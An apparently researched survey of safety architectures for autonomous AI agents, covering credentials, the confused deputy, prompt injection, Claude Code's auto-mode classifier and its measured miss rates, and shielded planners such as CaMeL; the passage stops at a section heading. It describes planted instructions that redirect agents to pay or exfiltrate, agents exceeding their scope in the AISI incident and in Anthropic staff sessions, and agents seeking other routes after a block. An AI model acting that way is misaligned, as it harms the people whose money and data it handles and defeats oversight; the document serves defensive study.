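# Safety architectures for autonomous AI agents: orchestration, scoped capabilities, identity and trust

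## AI agents and the permissions they act with

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools and takes some steps without asking a person first. A chatbot answers a question about unpaid invoices with text, while an agent can open the accounting system, read the invoices and send reminders. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists calendar management and software deployment among the jobs that organisations might give to agents.

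An agent's errors affect real systems, so developers surround the model with software that limits what it may do and records what it did. A safety architecture is the design of that software. Much of it is based on access control, a branch of computer security that predates language models and deals with who may do what to which data, and on whose behalf.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through a loop, which Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats these steps until the task is complete.

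Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent for a list of overdue supplier invoices. The model reads the request along with a description of the available tools. It then writes a tool call, a structured request to run an operation, in this case reading the invoice table. Other software runs the operation and adds the rows to the text that the model reads next. Two of the invoices have no due date, so the model writes another tool call to search the clerk's mailbox for the original emails. It reads those and repeats this process until it can return the list.

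The harness is the software that passes the tool calls to real systems and returns the results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says the Codex harness provides both the agent loop and the logic that executes each step. Usage varies a little, and Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* reserves "agent" for the whole loop of model, tools and memory. On either usage, the model can only output tool calls and the harness executes them, so the harness is an obvious place to check them. These checks are less effective when one of the tools is very general. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that can help with anything a person can do from the command line, and a single command can start a program whose later actions don't pass through the harness as tool calls.

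Many harnesses connect to outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it as an open standard in which developers make their data or tools available through an MCP server, and AI applications connect to that server as clients. Each request names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project illustrates its current version with a request to search for "otters". The project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

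### Whose credentials the agent uses

When the clerk's agent requests the invoice table, the accounting system must establish who or what is making the request (authentication) and decide whether that party may do what it asks (authorization). A password handles authentication, and a rule that clerks may read invoices handles authorization. Booth and colleagues note that MCP relies on existing standards for both, chiefly OAuth, in which a program presents a token that represents granted access.

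Agents often have no credentials of their own, so they use someone else's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the concept paper's authors, describes how this happens. People give an agent their personal or company login. Developers run an agent on their own machine under their own user account, which lets it do whatever they can do there, or they give it a long-lived API key, a fixed secret that gives any program presenting it access to a service. The key does not prove who is using it, and it usually gives access to far more of the service than one task requires. The post draws on public comments and talks with practitioners. It calls sharing logins a common pattern but gives no count of how many deployments use borrowed credentials.

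A company can also run its agents under a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person, so the agents don't need an employee's password. In the opinion piece *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026), who designs such systems, warns against using one generic service account for the person, the agent and the running program, because the logs should distinguish between them. A shared account also tends to collect every permission that any of its users has ever needed.

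Borrowing a login therefore conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its work requires. The clerk's login can send payments because the clerk's job includes paying suppliers. An agent that borrows the login to list overdue invoices can send payments too. Permission that an agent holds at all times, whether or not the current task needs it, is called ambient authority.

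People also have ambient authority, and companies mostly accept it. NIST is concerned about agents partly because they act quickly and at scale, and partly because they try several routes to a goal and are hard to predict. An agent with broad access may use a tool or dataset that nobody expected it to touch, and NIST's post mentions the deletion of entire datasets as a possible result.

The same unpredictability makes least privilege hard to apply. The author of a payroll program knows beforehand which tables it will read, but the clerk's agent discovered only halfway through its task that it needed the mailbox. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, propose that permissions should follow the agent's purpose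 and the user's current intent, so that a general-purpose agent would lose the ability to delete files while its task is creative writing. That seems the right goal, but some part of the system must infer the user's intent from the request, and that inference can be wrong, just as the agent's own can.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Excess permission matters more because agents can follow instructions from people they don't work for. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data that an agent reads, aiming to change what the agent does. For example, an email in the clerk's mailbox might contain a genuine-looking invoice and, below it, an instruction for any AI system to pay a certain account immediately.

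The model receives the clerk's request and the stranger's email in one prompt. Díaz and colleagues explain that current language models do not rigorously separate the instructions in a prompt from the outside material in it. Developers can mark where the outside material begins and train the model to ignore commands inside it, which makes attacks harder but not impossible. The agent's loop increases the risk because each round may bring in new outside text. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, a planted instruction can also remain there and take effect during a later, unrelated task.

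If the model follows the planted instruction, the payment goes out on the clerk's authority. The accounting system accepts the request because the login is valid and permits the payment.

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what the systems architect called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

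The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user was not allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write users' output into SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare did let a program declare whether it was using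 its own permissions or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy argues that the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority a given action relied on. UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides on a variant of the story, attributes the problem to too much ambient authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass in another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass in.

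Hardy's compiler is a close but inexact parallel to the clerk's agent. The compiler had two sources of authority and did exactly what its programmers had written. The agent may have only one source of authority, the clerk, but it takes direction from two parties, one of whom has no authority. Both systems check whether a program may perform an operation, but not on whose behalf. Stronger authentication would not have protected the billing file and would not stop the payment, because both systems identified the program correctly.

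Hardy's remedy partly applies to AI agents. An agent that holds only the right to read invoices cannot pay them, even if an email contains instructions to do so. If the clerk had asked it to pay the overdue invoices, it would need the right to pay, and an attacker could still try to change the account number by planting a line in the text it reads. The protection then depends on how precisely the permission specifies the payee and the amount.

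The fault also occurs in the software that connects agents to services. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns about servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. An attacker's client can then benefit from the consent a user gave for a different client.

### What the agent can do, what it may do, and what its principal meant

Planted text is only one way for an agent to end up doing something its principal did not want, the principal being the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. It helps to keep three things apart. What an agent can do depends on its skill and on everything within its reach. What it may do depends on the credentials it holds and the rules that systems enforce. What its principal meant it to do is often written down nowhere. For the clerk who wanted a list of overdue invoices, the three can come apart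 in several ways:

| Action | Can the agent do it? | May it do it? | Did the clerk mean it to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a supplier with the clerk's login | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open the payroll files with a password that someone left in a text file | Yes | No | No |
| Read older invoices in an archive closed to the clerk | No | No | Yes |

NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may come across stray credentials and use them, as in the payroll case. In the archive case, tight permissions mean the agent must either leave the job unfinished or ask for more access.

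The payment case is the hardest for access control because every check passes. This kind of failure does not require an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to "email Mike about the project update" and could send confidential information to the wrong Mike. A rule that covers only the sending of email would not block this, because the agent is allowed to send email and the tool works as designed.

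In a larger instance in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security evaluation, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which covers the model behind nine of those ten runs, explains "unsanctioned" as beyond the evaluation's intended scope. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, without specifically telling them to limit their use of it, and they did not break out of their test environment. Bhushan calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

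The figure is not a rate for agents in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and some runs had faulty task instructions. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The incident does show that agents can act in ways nobody meant to allow even when containment holds.

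One response is to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. In a later post, AISI (2026) attributes part of the incident to alignment failures. AISI also insists in that post that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is the argument for controls outside the model. The simplest such control is to ask a person to approve every step, but NIST expects frequent requests to teach people to click "allow" without reading. Many developers therefore use an action classifier, a model that judges each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

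Four other components address the problem with methods people use to divide work and grant permission. An orchestrator is a model or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and checks and combines their results. A capability token is an unforgeable credential that permits named actions on named resources under stated limits, such as reading the invoice table until five o'clock. A durable identity is an identifier that an agent keeps across tasks, so that an organisation can attach responsibility and a history to it. A trust model is a rule for setting an agent's next permissions based on its recorded behaviour.

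## Action classifiers: what they catch and what they leave open

Claude Code's auto mode probably has more published evidence than any other action classifier. Anthropic described it in March 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In Anthropic's own tests, it did far better than people clicking through permission prompts. But two academic tests found that it let through more than half of the actions it should have stopped. These results can both be right because the academic tests used requests that left out much of what the user would allow.

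### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a tool call takes one of three routes. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately, as do commands that match a narrow user-written rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because a developer can review them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Auto mode suspends broad user rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because a script can do almost anything.

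The classifier is a language model that judges a call in up to two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, for whether to block the call, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same input and reasons before deciding. This slower review allows most of the harmless calls that the filter flagged.

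The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside and switching off logs. The instructions also explain how to interpret the user's intent. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

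The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose, because an agent could write a persuasive excuse, such as claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions arrive in them. If a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to some address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier sees the command but not the page, and nothing in the user's messages explains the command. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

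Without tool results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" found that ID in a query or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection. According to its current documentation, *permission modes*, the classifier now also receives the project's file of standing instructions and, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, a note on that work.

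When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and continues, ideally by a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person decides. In March, unattended runs ended at that point. Under the current documentation, they continue without the blocked action. This keeps false alarms from ending long jobs, but it also means that repeated blocks no longer stop a run that nobody is watching.

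### The March measurements

Anthropic ran the pipeline on three sets of actions. It calls an agent "overeager" when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test set | Error counted | Filter alone | Filter and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
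| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the filter alone would have blocked about 850 of them, and the full system blocked about 40. The full system also misses more than the filter alone, because the review releases some calls that the filter had rightly caught. About 9 of the 52 overeager actions got through, and 57 of the 1,000 synthetic ones.

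The 17% rate is based on only 52 cases, so its standard 95% interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. The rate also applies only to dangerous attempts, and the March figures don't include how often agents make them. An organisation whose agents made 100 such attempts in a year would expect about 17 to run.

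### Approval fatigue and the comparison with people

Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who carefully approves every action. Many people are probably not that careful. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to the March account and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern routine commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do turn down some kinds of request.

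*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify this habit of clicking "allow" unread, known as approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability. Unclear permission prompts make it worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

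The August post directly compares people with the classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, and about 110 got past both. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

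Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product. The testers were not risking their own work, and clearly dangerous commands are easy for a classifier to catch. The 13.6% is better read as a figure for people working through a long series of prompts than as a measure of human judgment in general.

People did much better in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Seven of its eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions, but they had only eighteen prompts to read, all in plain language. In another group, a model screened the actions first and referred all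 seven to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Referring the right action to a person therefore achieves little if the person approves it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and in that model a system that refers more actions can end up less safe, though the paper does not show this with real reviewers.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison was not randomised, so people who use auto mode may do different work, and the post does not include the number of sessions behind either percentage.

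Two outside firms attacked the system for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% may be slightly too low because it includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate in ordinary use.

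Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

### When the request leaves out the rules

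The academic tests cover ordinary requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for routine maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, and left the permitted scope deliberately vague. They checked 253 actions against an answer key. Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope.

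Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited the underlying file to get the same effect. But even among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and do not claim to contradict that figure.

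*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) used the same tasks to find out why classifiers fail on them. It tested a newer version of Claude Code alongside OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones, so it blocked both kinds at fairly similar rates. Codex approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions and Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. These counts are small, and the verdicts were unstable. In three passes over the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's classifier approved 13, then 10, then 16.

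Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the user's request or in the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. A careful person reading only the request might well have approved the deletion too.

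Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and component. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. Using a stronger model did not produce a similar improvement. When the agents reran the full tasks with the added sentence, none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope proposal. The researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. Real users would have to work out and write down those limits themselves, and the study did not test partial or mistaken ones.

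### What judging single actions cannot supply

Missing rules are only part of the difficulty with consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a repository's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

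Anthropic's current documentation deals with this by requiring users to name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch, to clear a block. The approval normally covers only that one action. Users can also state limits, and "don't push" will block a push. However, the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation at every check instead of storing them as rules, so a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, the documentation recommends a deny rule in the settings.

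That points to a second gap, because a classifier's verdict is the only thing stopping an agent from taking any bad action its credentials allow. Retries make a miss more likely, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal. If an agent tried three versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Misses on similar actions are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but it would still be higher than for a single try.

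*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a safeguard would permit if an agent asked. For 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, it presented each safeguard with tool calls that the task did not need. Each call was weighted by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affected other people or funds. Weighted this way, auto mode allowed about 30% of the unneeded calls, not much less than the 36% or so allowed by a plain list of permitted tool names with no limit on recipients or amounts. Four research systems running on the same model allowed between 8% and 11%.

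This is a harsh test for a coding product that aims to stop dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. The test also scored auto mode only on calls that the agent agreed to issue. Still, the unnecessary calls it allowed included some that the benchmark's own attacks rely on.

Anthropic has since added hard denies, which are categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. Consent no longer matters for these actions, but the classifier must still recognise them. In other products, recognising a problem doesn't always prevent approval. Yang and colleagues found that, with the limits spelled out, Codex rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but still approved 16 of them. In most of those cases, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

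A classifier also cannot establish who is acting and for whom. It reads messages that the harness presents as the user's, but it cannot independently verify who wrote them. When one agent delegates to another, the delegating agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so Anthropic adds checks at the handover. The classifier's approval also does not change the credentials on the request, so when an agent uses a person's login, the credentials still do not show which of them is making the request.

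Ownership raises a similar problem. A user who says "cancel my job" is claiming to own the job, but the ownership record is in another system. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on this in a common set-up. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they could not read earlier tool results, and 4% when they could. Giving the classifier those results would reopen the channel that Anthropic closed against planted instructions, unless the ownership facts came from a source that an attacker could not write to.

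Finally, auto mode retains little information from one task to the next. Within a session, the classifier can read earlier tool calls and the harness counts blocked actions, but no step in the documented decision order depends on how the agent behaved in earlier sessions. An agent that tried to use a stray password yesterday gets the same treatment today as one with a clean six-month record.

The rules people write into their settings do carry over, and they tend to be broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and many of those rules covered an entire scripting language. A history of clicking "allow" is not a good basis for wider permissions either. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

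### The case for keeping the classifier

Defenders of classifiers can reply that no list of rules covers everything an agent might try. Anthropic gives examples from its own staff. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control. A rule could have banned the public site in advance, but a fixed rule can't determine whether a role is too broad, because that depends on what the user asked for.

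Rules can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks, and they can fail to block overreach. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, auto mode reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by 3.4 percentage points, while one of the stricter systems reduced it by 35 points. Another system was stricter than auto mode but caused no measurable reduction. In Yan's experiment, a third group of participants wrote their own rules by setting "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups.

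The reply is a good reason to keep a classifier, but it doesn't make a wrong verdict any less harmful. Some companies already put fixed limits around the classifier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published as marketing, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban recursive deletes and other highly dangerous commands in their settings. The payroll company Gusto, it reports, sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy that narrows their permissions before auto mode judges anything. If the classifier wrongly approves a call that goes through the proxy, the call can still do only what the proxy permits.

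## Orchestrators: who plans, who delegates and who checks

Gusto's proxy limits the damage from a wrong decision. Developers can also change which model makes the decision. A typical coding agent reads outside text and chooses its next action in the same conversation. An orchestrator can separate the two by handing the reading to a different model.

Suppose the accounts clerk now asks an agent to collect this month's invoices, match them to orders and prepare the payments. The orchestrator has four jobs. It plans the steps and their order. It assigns scope by deciding which subagent gets which part of the work, with which data and tools. It chooses who verifies the matches. It also decides which results to accept, including when one subagent reports that an invoice is genuine and another reports that it looks forged. One model may do all four jobs, or a programmer may settle some of them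 in code beforehand.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegating work from dividing it up, because a delegate also receives authority and some responsibility for the outcome. Choosing a subagent is therefore a security decision as well as a question of cost and skill.

### Three designs

In the most restrictive design, an ordinary program fixes the steps and calls a language model only for particular judgments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must find the files containing this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads every file and also sends the email, an instruction planted in one file could make it send other documents to an attacker. Instead, the program gives each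 file to a separate model that can only answer whether the file contains an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file wrongly marked as an invoice, but could achieve the same thing by supplying a real invoice.

But the programmer has to foresee what the task will require. The clerk's first agent found halfway through its work that it needed the mailbox, and a fixed program would have had no step for that.

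At the other extreme, a model directs subagents freely. It reads each result, then decides what to do next, which subagent to call and when to stop. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding harnesses that can work this way: OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi. The orchestrating model gets a list of subagents with short descriptions and calls one much as it would any other tool. This design handles tasks that nobody foresaw, but whatever a subagent brings back from a web page can influence every later decision.

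A shielded planner falls between these two. A model still writes the plan, but before any outside text arrives, and it never reads that text.

| Design | Who chooses the steps | What planted text can still change | Tasks that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | A programmer, in advance | A model's answer at one step | Anything the programmer did not foresee |
| Free orchestrator | A model, after each result | Answers, steps and the choice of subagents | Few |
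| Shielded planner | A model, before it meets outside text | Values that the planned steps use | Tasks whose steps depend on what the text says |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they rely on current language models, so they propose giving up some generality. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work that supports them, in which attackers got past twelve recent softer defences, including marking where outside text begins, by adapting to the defence.

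### CaMeL step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, the reference point for shielded planners. CaMeL builds on developer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which the model that has tools never reads untrusted text, and a second model without tools reads it instead. Suppose the clerk asks such a system to pay the latest invoice from the company's paper supplier.

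1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and writes a short program. The program searches the mailbox for the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and sends the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable whose content the privileged model never sees.
3. To extract the account number, the program calls the quarantined model. That model reads the email and returns a value, but it cannot call a tool or change the program.
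4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL's name for these records is "capabilities", although they are labels on data and not credentials like the capability tokens defined earlier.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. A payment policy might require the account number to come from a trusted source, such as the company's supplier register. This one came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment or refers it to a person.

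If the email tells the system to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no line that forwards mail. A false account number is harder to deal with, because the program would pay the wrong account while following its plan exactly. Only the policy check in step 5 can prevent that. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that such an attack needs no instruction, only a wrong value in data the program uses.

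In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. They ran each banking task three times with two different models, then paired every task with nine attacks. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

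| CaMeL set-up | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| No policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| With policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| With policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

The policy checks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The sample of sixteen tasks is small and the margins of error are wide, but the drop was similar for both models. The checks also stopped the remaining successful attacks, though the attack success rate was already below 1% without them. Separating the two models prevented most of the attacks, since 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack required a tool call that the program would not normally contain.

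The policy checks are more useful than these results suggest. In the other 47 pairings, the attack could succeed using only the planned calls, yet it did so in only 3 of 282 runs without the checks. AgentDojo is older than CaMeL, so its attacks were not written to exploit a planner that never reads them. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on supplying false values, and the checks are the main protection against those.

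Two attacks succeeded even though they needed a tool call that the plan should not have included. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, which gave the file's author control of the plan.

### What later work does about the cost

The checks block legitimate tasks because these often depend on outside data. For example, a new supplier's account number may come from an email. Girrens and Wang found a similar problem in their own system, SPA, which also plans before it reads anything. Its checks reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

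SPA mainly addresses instructions planted in an agent's memory. When a later request draws on a stored invoice, SPA shows the planner only a description of what is in storage. The stored value keeps its label, and SPA retrieves the value only when the plan runs. In tests that spanned several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

Another response is to let some outside data through deliberately. In an agent built by Garby and colleagues, the planner can mark a data flow as acceptable, but only before it reads any outside text. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels cannot separate data from instructions in such cases, because the user has told the agent to treat the data as instructions.

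Garby and colleagues also wrote computer-checked proofs that their system tracks labels correctly. CaMeL has no such proofs, and they found errors in its tracking that could let private information leak.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier tests were unfair to protected agents. The tests gave these agents no human help, but compared them with unprotected agents that in practice would stop for approval before any consequential action. The paper instead counts the approvals each agent needs. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed. FIDES, a system related to CaMeL, needed 18.8 because it asked only when an action failed a policy check.

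The researchers' own planner is also given the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked. No people took part, and the researchers assumed a person would approve every request in a successful run.

Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but each prompt may now matter more. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that lists ten jobs, where a person can approve the email's content once instead of approving ten separate actions. If that person misses a planted eleventh job, the planner will treat it as trusted too.

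### How delegation launders authority

A quarantined model has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a bad answer. Most subagents have tools and need instructions. In Claude Code, those instructions take the place of the user's messages, and Anthropic warns that every delegated task therefore looks fully authorised to the subagent.

Suppose the clerk asks for a list of overdue invoices, and the orchestrator decides it would be helpful to pay them. It tells a subagent to pay three suppliers. A classifier that monitors only the subagent sees what appears to be an explicit request for three payments. The clerk never asked for them, but the orchestrator's decision now looks like the clerk's consent. This can happen without an attacker, and a second delegation would put the action another step away from anything the clerk wrote.

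Anthropic runs its classifier at both ends of a handoff. At delegation, the classifier judges the instruction while it can still see the user's own messages, and it can refuse. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a harmless task may have led the subagent to a page with planted instructions. If the review finds a problem, the harness still delivers the results, but with a warning in front of them.

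The check at delegation is stronger than the return check because it comes before any harm. By the time the return check runs, the subagent may already have paid the suppliers, and the orchestrator can misjudge the warning. But because the return check only warns, a false alarm doesn't throw away hours of good work. Anthropic's March figures include no separate error rate for handoffs. The check at delegation also depends on judging what the user consented to, which was the classifier's main weakness in those tests.

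Longer chains make the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management research, the zone of indifference, for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If agent A instructs B and B instructs C, each may pass on a slightly wrong instruction because it breaks no obvious rule. They propose fixed points in a chain where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and get new authority from the person at the top. An agent can't pay damages, so accepting liability only works if somebody can trace the agent to a company or person who can. They also propose attenuation, under which each agent passes on only part of its own permissions.

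### Splitting work until each part can be verified

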